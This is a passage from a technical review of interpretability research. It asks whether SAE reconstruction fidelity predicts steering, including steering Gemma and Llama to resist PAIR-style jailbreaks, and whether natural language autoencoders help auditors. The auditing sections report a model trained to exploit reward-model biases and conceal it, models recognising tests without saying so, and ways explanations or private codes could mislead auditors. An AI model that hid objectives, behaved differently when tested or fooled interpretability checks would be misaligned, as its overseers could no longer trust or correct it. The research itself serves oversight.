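A latent that detects a concept well may have no effect when used to steer the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether fidelity predicts success at steering. It used 13 Gemma Scope SAEs to make Gemma 2 models resist jailbreaks, and found no consistent relationship between an SAE's FVU or L0 and how much safety the model gained for a given loss of its other abilities.

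### What the model receives

To steer with an SAE, an experimenter encodes the activation h as latents z, adds a change δ to one or more of them, and decodes the result. Most experimenters then add back the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model receives

D(z + δ) + b + (h − Dz − b) = h + Dδ

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving the original activation plus Dδ, a weighted sum of the chosen latents' directions. If δ is the same at every token, the experimenter can compute Dδ once and discard the SAE. Assogba and colleagues did this and got the same activations, and the step ran 13 to 29 times faster. SAEs with FVUs of 0.4 and 0.1 would steer equally well if they supplied the same Dδ.

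Fidelity can therefore matter only if training for it produces better directions or makes the right ones easier to find. A good steering direction has a causal effect on the output. For a small push of size s along a direction d, some output F, such as the log-probability of a refusal, changes by about

s × (d · ∇F)

where ∇F is the gradient, which measures how sensitive F is to each entry of the activation. The squared error that SAEs train on doesn't include ∇F, so it can reward directions that the later layers ignore.

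### Thirteen SAEs and one task

Assogba and colleagues choose latents by comparing a harmful request on its own with the same words inside a jailbreak. They keep the latents whose activity on those words shifts consistently, then push the highest-ranked ones back towards their levels in the plain request. Their safety score falls when the model gives harmful help, and their utility score averages results on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. Stronger steering raises safety and lowers utility, so each SAE has a curve of safety against utility instead of a single score.

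The 13 SAEs had different target sparsities and covered the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Neither FVU nor L0, both measured on the experiment's own data, had a consistent monotonic relationship with the safety–utility curve. Assogba and colleagues think that whether an SAE contains useful directions for jailbreaks at the chosen layer matters more than either metric. They still expect extremely poor reconstruction to hurt, and they limit their conclusion to the range they tested.

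The 13 SAEs also provide limited evidence because they fall into three groups of about four, one for the 2B model and two for the 9B model. If fidelity made no difference, the ranking of four SAEs by steering performance would still match their fidelity ranking, or exactly reverse it, 2 times in 24, or about 8% of the time. Even a perfect ordering within a group of four would therefore not be significant at the 5% level. Pooling all 13 would mix different models, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time.

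The SAEs also share one basic design, so FVU varies mostly because L0 does, and only a test at matched L0 could separate the effects of the two. The comparison still helps users choose an SAE from a published set, which is the decision most of them face. A lower FVU wasn't a good reason to prefer one SAE over another for this task.

The choice of latents had a much clearer effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, Assogba and colleagues kept the same SAE, and therefore the same FVU, but removed the comparison of matching words and the statistical filter, and steered with the latents that changed most. Safety was high, but utility collapsed.

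An SAE with zero reconstruction error wouldn't have solved this problem. If the experimenter steered with every latent of such an SAE, Dδ would be the average difference between the two sets of activations, which anyone can compute without an SAE. When Assogba and colleagues steered with that average difference on the matching words, increasing the steering strength didn't improve safety. The SAE was useful because it let them leave out most of that difference.

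With selected latents, the method did well against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. When Assogba and colleagues allowed no utility measure to fall by more than 0.25, the method raised safety on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 0.67, compared with 0.18 for the average difference over whole prompts. On Gemma 2 9B it raised safety only from 0.19 to 0.34, compared with 0.22. Simpler defences remain competitive on the paper's main set of jailbreaks. A written reminder to behave responsibly raised safety by 6 to 11 percentage points across four models, with almost no loss of utility. SAE steering raised it by 7 to 17 points when each utility measure could fall by up to 10 points, but did worse than the reminder on Llama.

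Few people would have picked these latents by their labels. The top 25 for Llama included one for free-speech law, but also ones for musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes.

### AxBench and the choice of latents

Labels were central to the best-known negative result on SAE steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, with 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

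Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than adding the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept. But the test used each latent's label without checking it. Those labels are usually based on the text on which a latent is active, which may have little to do with its effect on the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated these two properties. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would most promote if the model turned it straight into a prediction. They then strengthen the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure

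output score = P(after) − P(before), with P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. A high score means the latent promotes the tokens its direction suggests.

The latents that detect a concept most clearly are often poor ones to steer with, because few latents scored highly on both their output and how well their direction matched the words that activated them. One latent from an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" from a later layer had an output score of 0.81 and, at the right strength, produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

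Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, with these results:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Average difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

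The two- to threefold improvement they report is correct relative to the original AxBench scores, but much of it appeared in their own rerun on all latents, before any filtering. Compared with that rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered scores also exclude concepts whose latents failed the test, while the other methods were scored on the full list. Filtering identifies latents that will work, but doesn't help a user whose concept has none. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a 2025 study of 90 SAEs, also raised steering scores by selecting latents for their effect on the output.

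Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels by matching latents to the tags that users had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They removed rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches on each site, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B then came close to AxBench's LoRA score but scored below prompting.

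In one example, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent correctly gave the French for "good evening" but then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the answer scored 1.5. In another, the model was steered with a "China" latent and answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

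Their result is less of a reversal than it may appear. Common tags with a good match are easier targets than AxBench's often obscure descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

In the rerun by Arad and colleagues, filtering nearly doubled the score at layer 20 without changing the SAEs, so their FVU stayed the same. Jørgensen and Hansen's main SAEs had about 10 or 11 active latents per token, fewer than the AxBench SAEs. Sparser SAEs of the same design normally reconstruct worse, so steering probably improved while fidelity fell. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference between their own sparser and denser SAEs, which suggests that most of the gain came from the labels and choice of latents.

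A steering score depends on both the SAE and the rule used to choose its latents. If the rule often picks latents that have no effect, the score could fail to reflect a real advantage of a more faithful SAE. Someone whose steering fails should probably try other latents before training a more faithful SAE, though the AxBench dispute doesn't show that fidelity is irrelevant.

### Scores that mispredict interventions

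Researchers often choose latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose two entries of an activation are equal on every natural prompt, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first entry correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone has no effect. Observing the model on natural prompts can't reveal this because the two entries never differ.

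Guo and colleagues prove that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts, the observed data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the model. The proof covers every score calculated from activations and outputs on natural prompts, including FVU, although the paper doesn't discuss FVU.

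Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate the gradient instead. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes for four pairs of models and SAEs, on tasks such as naming a country's language. For latents with large probe coefficients, the median coefficient overstated the effect of a small push by a factor of roughly 130 to 400, depending on the model, while the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly.

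The researchers also switched off single latents. When this changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 91–97% of the time, and the probe did so 17–35% of the time. The probe did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change for the many latents that were active only on earlier tokens.

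Gradient-based predictions become unreliable for strong interventions. At five times a latent's largest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the predicted one by more than half for most latents. Arad and colleagues' output score avoids this problem because it is measured under a strong intervention, though only on one prompt.

Guo and colleagues found that, at a more moderate steering strength, the gradient ranked the most effective latent first in 16 of 28 comparisons, and the probe coefficient did so in one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so a method that considers only the top scores may overlook useful latents.

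### When the reconstruction stays in

Reconstruction error cancels only if the experimenter adds it back. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) do not add it back in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. Their method trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next, working backwards from a final layer trained to match the model's output. During steering, it replaces the activations at every layer with reconstructions, so errors build up through the network.

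A poor reconstruction would change the model's answers even without steering, so Kaneko and colleagues measure each tool's gains against its own unsteered reconstruction. They also adjust the steering strength until every tool changes the next-token predictions by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05. The tasks are to make generated text more positive or negative and to make the model choose true answers more often. Across eight models, the new method had the largest gain in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

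Higher fidelity was still associated with better steering. The table shows four of the eight tools tested on GPT-2 Large. Output KL measures how much the model's predictions change when a reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer, averaged over layers. Like delta loss, it is a measure of the model's behaviour. The sentiment shift is the average change in the probability that a classifier assigns to "positive".

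| Tool | Output KL | Sentiment shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| TopK SAE | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.049 | 0.174 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.046 | 0.197 |

Across all eight tools on this model, lower output KL has a rank correlation of 0.95 with larger sentiment shifts and 0.98 with larger gains in truthfulness. Among nine versions of the new method with different limits on active latents, the correlation between lower output KL and larger sentiment shifts is 0.94.

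This is the best evidence that some form of fidelity predicts steering. The tools were trained on the same text, and Kaneko and colleagues matched the number of active latents for most of them. But the largest model has only about 2 billion parameters, and the tests don't include adversarial prompts such as the jailbreaks that Assogba and colleagues used.

The two studies may also disagree because they measure different kinds of fidelity. Unlike training on squared error, training on the model's output favours directions that later layers use, which should lower output KL and help with steering. The end-to-end SAE, which is trained on the model's predictions, fits this explanation because it steers better than an ordinary SAE. The sparse-to-sparse method also reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than a version trained only for reconstruction.

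Alternatively, tools with a low output KL may steer better because they damage the model less, leaving more coherent behaviour to steer. Measuring gains relative to each tool's own unsteered reconstruction reduces this problem but may not remove it. Repeating the comparison with the reconstruction error added back would help distinguish the two explanations. If output KL still predicted steering performance, the advantage would have to come from the directions themselves.

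## Auditing with natural language explanations of activations

Developers usually audit a model before releasing it, often without a target behaviour to probe for or steer. NLAs don't need a target, because the verbalizer describes an activation without a question from the auditor. But developers train and score NLAs on how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation, while auditors mostly want the verbalizer's description.

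### How auditors use the explanations

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over one such conversation and found references to Russian in the explanations long before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

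In another case, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to an output, supported this. In both cases, researchers used the NLA to form a hypothesis and another method to test it.

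Such tests are necessary because the explanations contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme are true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are true more often than those that appear once. Auditors therefore read for recurring themes. They also have to choose which tokens to examine, because each explanation is about 500 tokens long, which makes it impractical to explain every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

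NLAs can also suggest that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of such recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

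Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with tests, and had prompts rewritten to look more realistic. The signs generally became more or less common as expected. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would respond the same way. The results are therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it believes it is in a test.

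### Finding a hidden objective

An audit has a known right answer if researchers plant the objective themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and ran a blind auditing game with it. According to Denamganaï, interpretability tools helped the auditors, but searching the training data by meaning was also a strong method.

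Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases common to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One invented bias favours recipes that include chocolate, and another penalises advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this.

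The auditor was an AI agent. To win, it had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon; listing odd habits was not enough. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even those with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found explanations that referred to known reward-model biases.

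The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. The researchers had trained both tools on ordinary text that did not include the invented documents. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE only if its training data included those documents. The NLA began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. This is a legitimate advantage, since an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy of it, but it has little to do with reconstruction fidelity.

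The explanations also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never reward models, while one trained on a layer just before the midpoint mentioned both.

When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they found the invented documents almost immediately and the NLA did not help. It did help when they could search all the training data. In that condition, agents tended to search the later data first, apparently because they expected misalignment to start there.

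These results are encouraging, but they come from one artificial model, and more than 80% of the audits with an NLA and no training data still failed. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. The researchers changed an earlier grading rule that had undervalued evidence from the model's internals, and the change probably favours NLAs.

The results on AuditBench are less favourable, because the best tools there worked by prompting. According to Denamganaï, those tools also beat activation oracles, which are language models trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations. Both benchmarks measure success directly, so they help an auditor decide whether to use a tool. But neither compares NLAs that differ only in fidelity, so they can't show whether a higher FVE would have helped.

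### Fidelity and usefulness during training

Fidelity rises during a training run, so researchers can save the NLA at several stages and test whether its explanations become more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for three Claude models, using five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain. Scores on all five rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, for example, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

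Other qualities didn't improve. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the writing got worse. The researchers also retrained verbalizers from four stages of the run to answer questions about activations. The version from before reinforcement learning sometimes beat the later ones despite its lower FVE.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked usefulness during training in more detail, using several tests modelled on auditing tasks. They trained NLAs for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B in 12 runs of 500 iterations, with three random seeds for each of four versions of the training recipe. In most tests, a language model reads the explanation and tries to answer a question whose answer the researchers know.

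| Test | What the explanation should reveal | Score after iteration 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | A word that a specially trained model keeps secret | Rose for most of training |
| Injected concept | A concept the researchers added by steering | Rose for most of training |
| Misleading hint | Whether a hint caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| Blog author | Which of three age groups the author belongs to | Flat |
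| Historical period | Which of three eras a prose excerpt comes from | Fell |
| MATH | A plausible technique behind an answer given without written working | Fell |

Other tests measured whether the explanations revealed an essay writer's native language and how many of their claims about the text were accurate. A test for invented facts in the model's answers was too noisy to compare recipes.

The hint test resembles a problem auditors often face. The prompt contains 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. If Qwen gives the marked answer, the researchers remove the square and ask again. The hint caused the error if Qwen then answers correctly, but not if it repeats the mistake.

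The tests of age, period and native language check whether an NLA can reveal information the model doesn't report when asked. Qwen guessed these attributes more accurately from the explanations than from the original text for almost all 32 phrasings of the question. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA may add less here for more capable models.

Every score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the scores diverged. On the MATH and historical-period tests, later training raised fidelity but reduced usefulness, an example of the surrogate paradox.

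Bazzani and Mossing offer three explanations for why a score might stop rising:

- **The activations don't contain the information.** This may be true of hints and authors' ages, where neither longer training nor better recipes helped. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring period or native language.
- **The activations contain the information, but training doesn't reward it.** A detail about the maths technique may contribute little to reconstruction, so other details replace it.
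- **Training rewards the information, but the NLA hasn't yet learned to report it.** The secret words and injected concepts fit this case, since their scores were still rising late in training.

The second explanation is plausible because an NLA's explanations can't exceed 150 tokens, so a phrase that improves the reconstruction may displace one that an auditor needs. Quoting the text is one way to improve the reconstruction. An NLA given activations from 12 consecutive tokens wrote explanations that repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text word for word, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. Much of an NLA's FVE can therefore come from text that the auditor already has.

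The three explanations remain conjectures, and all 12 runs used the same fairly small model. But Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin found something similar: reinforcement learning raised FVE while the NLA's explanations got worse or fluctuated at revealing planted behaviours. A low FVE is a good sign that an NLA needs more training. After the early gains, a developer has to test the NLA on auditing tasks to know whether further training helps.

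Bazzani and Mossing also improved their NLAs by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. For a final 50 iterations, they added a reward for accurate claims. The improved NLA beat the ordinary one on most tests, and the added reward substantially raised the accuracy of its claims. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, mainly because its text became vague.

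### A code of two words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will understand the explanations correctly. The proof changes what the words mean without changing what the reconstructor outputs.

Suppose an activation is +1 when a model is being honest and −1 when it is lying. A verbalizer V writes "honest" for +1 and "lying" for −1. A reconstructor R turns "honest" back into +1 and "lying" back into −1. Now let σ be the rule that swaps the two words, and build a second NLA from the first:

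V′(h) = σ(V(h))
R′(t) = R(σ⁻¹(t))

The new verbalizer writes the opposite word, and the new reconstructor swaps the words back before reading them. For any activation h,

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

because σ⁻¹ undoes σ. The two NLAs produce these results:

| Activation | First NLA's text | Second NLA's text | Reconstruction by either NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (honest) | "honest" | "lying" | +1 |
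| −1 (lying) | "lying" | "honest" | −1 |

Both NLAs have an FVE of 1, but an auditor who takes the words at face value is always right with the first and always wrong with the second.

The argument works for any one-to-one relabelling of all possible texts. It also works when reconstruction is imperfect, because both NLAs make the same errors. So any score that depends only on the activation and its reconstruction is the same for both. The auditor's success differs, because it depends on whether the words in the NLA's text mean what the auditor takes them to mean. Reading the relabelled text with ordinary meanings is equivalent to reading the original text with the meanings swapped.

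The proof establishes only a possibility, and as Denamganaï notes, fidelity and readability could still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces. The warm start on English summaries makes a complete reversal of meanings unlikely.

Milder private codes do occur in small artificial settings. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on texts made from templates, so every fact in them was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. When an independently trained reconstructor was given the same explanations, 8–23% of the statements affected by such codes influenced its reconstruction, compared with 53–89% for the original reconstructor.

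The evidence from larger NLAs is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï gave reconstructors explanations from a different family of NLA. With Qwen's explanations, the outside reconstructor separated true accounts from false ones as well as the original reconstructor did, but with Gemma's it did worse in one version of the test.

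Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that is a closer real counterpart to the proof. They warm-started one NLA on implausible explanations. By the end of training, its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the standard NLA's 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. The standard NLA had started at 21%, so the plausibility of its claims fell while training improved its reconstruction.

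### Identification and discrimination

An explanation in ordinary English can still fail to help a reader tell true claims from false ones. During training, the reconstructor has to recover one activation from the text, but nothing requires the text to rule out a similar, false account of that activation. Denamganaï therefore predicted that readers of NLA explanations would be good at recognising the conversation an activation came from (identification) but poor at telling a true account of that conversation from a close but false one (discrimination).

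To test this, Denamganaï ran Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on existing conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and took one activation near the end of each. This gave 96 usable conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then up to eight altered versions of each account with one or two claims changed, such as "reality-shifting" to "time-travelling". Another language model, acting as judge, then read either the NLA's explanation or the transcript and chose which account matched it.

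The score is the share of false accounts that the judge ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, but a judge can do better than that by spotting signs of editing in the rivals. Denamganaï measured this by giving the judge evidence from the wrong conversation, and defined the gain as

gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

A gain of 0% means that the right evidence didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The results for Qwen were:

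| Judge reads | Identification score | Discrimination score | Score with wrong evidence | Discrimination gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

When Denamganaï reworded the true account so that it no longer shared phrasing with the alternatives, the gain was still about 12% with the explanation and 92% with the transcript. For Gemma, the explanation gave a gain of about 25%. Simpler readers did worse. One compared accounts by feeding them through the NLA's reconstructor, and its gain for Qwen fell from 18% to a statistically insignificant 2% after the rewording.

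The transcript's near-perfect result is partly due to the test's design, because a judge that read the transcript had already filtered out unconvincing rivals. The low gains are only partly due to the NLA. A linear probe that read the activation directly had a gain of only 17%, or 5% after the rewording, so the activation may not contain many of the details in an easily readable form. An auditor would also read explanations at many tokens, whereas this test used one.

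An auditor can learn what a conversation was about by reading the transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï's second experiment concerns whether a hint caused the model's answer, which the transcript can't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, so the two kinds of transcript looked alike.

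No reader of the explanations had a gain above 8% on sets of questions designed so that knowing the right answers gave no advantage. None of the explanations for either model mentioned a hint. Yet linear probes partly separated the two cases from the same activations, with AUROCs of 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma.

This counts somewhat against Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that their hint test stopped improving because activations lack the information. The hints and models differ between the studies, so both findings could be right. But if the information is usually present, the more likely problem is that the reconstruction objective rewards the verbalizer little for reporting it.

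Denamganaï's percentages may not hold for NLAs in general. The study covers one released NLA for each of two models, with a single random seed and one explanation per activation. Rerunning the experiment can change an explanation because of small numerical differences. The same Qwen model wrote all the true and false accounts in the first experiment.

### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

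Šekrst and Geld illustrate the weakness with a hypothetical explanation: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. An auditor wants to know the second part, but whether or not it is true, it improves the score only if it moves the reconstruction closer to the activation.

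They conclude that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. To test the description, researchers need to intervene and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a few explanations by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. About half the time, the model's line then ended in a rhyme that fitted the edit. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but argue that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also point out that such checks are hardest for the things auditors most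 want to find, such as a real hidden objective, where nobody knows the right answer.

Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often explanations are wrong. Dingeto measured a related quantity by changing one specific claim at a time in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mainly on the explanation's general subject.

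The 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many specific facts may also be missing from the activation itself, since a probe recovered them about a third as accurately as it recovered the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link between reconstruction and truth when they deleted claims about the text. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

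Dingeto tried training the verbalizer so that the reconstruction would depend on more of the verbalizer's claims. The training measure improved, but a separate check of individual claims showed no change, because the verbalizer had only restructured its sentences.

Changing the language model itself worked better. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, to keep a chosen list of words easy for a linear probe to read from its activations. A new NLA's statements about which of these words appeared in the text were then true 44–46% of the time, compared with about 6% for an ordinary version of the model. More usefully, a separate probe could distinguish true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary version.

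The probe also withstood deliberate deception better than the reconstruction score did. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty for the false word, so an auditor relying on the score would have had little warning. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. The specially trained model had this advantage only for words that the developer chose before training, so the method can't check claims about an objective that nobody anticipated.

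## Whether other interpretability metrics do better

Fidelity has a weak record on detection, steering and auditing, but nobody has shown that any of the other quick-to-compute metrics in SAEBench predicts success at a safety task. Some of them measure useful properties that fidelity misses, but none distinguishes one SAE from another as cleanly as MSE does.

### How the rival scores work

Karvonen and colleagues score each SAE on eight metrics. Three are loss recovered, the unlearning test and a measure of feature absorption. The other five are the main alternatives to fidelity.

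The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description of it. GPT-4o-mini writes the description after reading passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens highlighted. It then reads 14 new passages without highlights, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and guesses which activate it. The score is the share of correct guesses, averaged over 1,000 latents. A random passage seldom activates a given latent, so a judge that always answered "none" would score about 10/14, or 0.71. A typical SAE's score of 0.84 is therefore less than halfway from 0.71 to 1.

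Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, using only the k latents that best separate positive from negative examples. The original version has 35 tasks from five datasets. A later version uses the 113 classification tasks on which SAE probes failed to outperform ordinary probes.

RAVEL tests whether changing a model's latents can make it place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city. Karvonen and colleagues encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learn which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and put the decoded result into the model. They leave out the reconstruction error because adding it back lowered the scores, presumably since the error still carries information about Paris. A poor reconstruction can therefore damage the model's answers, so RAVEL scores partly depend on fidelity.

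Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a shortcut. The researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. They then set the N latents most closely related to gender to zero and test the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained to detect the profession without the shortcut. If accuracy rises from 65% to 79% and the ideal is 93%, SCR is 14/28, or 0.5.

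Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. The researchers train one probe per profession, zero the N latents that matter most to one of them, and compute

TPP = fall in that probe's accuracy − average fall in the other probes' accuracy

and average the result over the professions. If zeroing the "dentist" latents costs the dentist probe 30 percentage points and the other probes 4, the difference is 0.26. A high TPP means that each profession has its own latents.

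### Matryoshka SAEs and wider dictionaries

For each language model in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of all seven designs on the same text in the same order, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000.

The Matryoshka design stood out. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary, while a Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct them with only its first 2,000 latents, say, and again with its first 8,000. Training minimises the sum of these errors. The first latents therefore have to cover general concepts without the specialised ones, which discourages absorption. The full dictionary reconstructs slightly worse because training no longer optimises for it alone.

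At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, it was best on five of the eight scores: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On absorption and SCR, designs of this kind led by 30–40%. A developer who chose by fidelity would have picked BatchTopK, even though Matryoshka separated concepts best.

The weakest design did have the lowest fidelity. The original ReLU SAE came last on loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and its lead on SCR did not appear on the much smaller model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think a model that small may not represent the tested concepts well enough.

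Widening the dictionary also improved fidelity but made concepts harder to separate. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised loss recovered and automated interpretability scores for all designs, but absorption worsened and SCR fell for most of them. Matryoshka was again the exception, as its SCR generally rose and its absorption worsened only slightly. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, showed the same pattern as the other designs, and their TPP scores also fell.

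The likely reason is that a wider dictionary lets training replace one general latent with many specific ones. For example, a narrow SAE might have a single latent for text about women, while a wide one has separate latents for "she", "Mrs", women's first names and so on. Each specific latent fits its own passages more closely, so reconstruction improves. But removing gender from the representation now requires finding all of these latents. If there are 40 and the test removes 20, much of the concept remains.

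SCR might also fall because 20 latents are a smaller share of a large dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by removing between 5 and 500 latents, and most designs still did worse when wider, though ReLU did better. Undertraining is harder to rule out, since all the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, which may have been too few for the widest ones.

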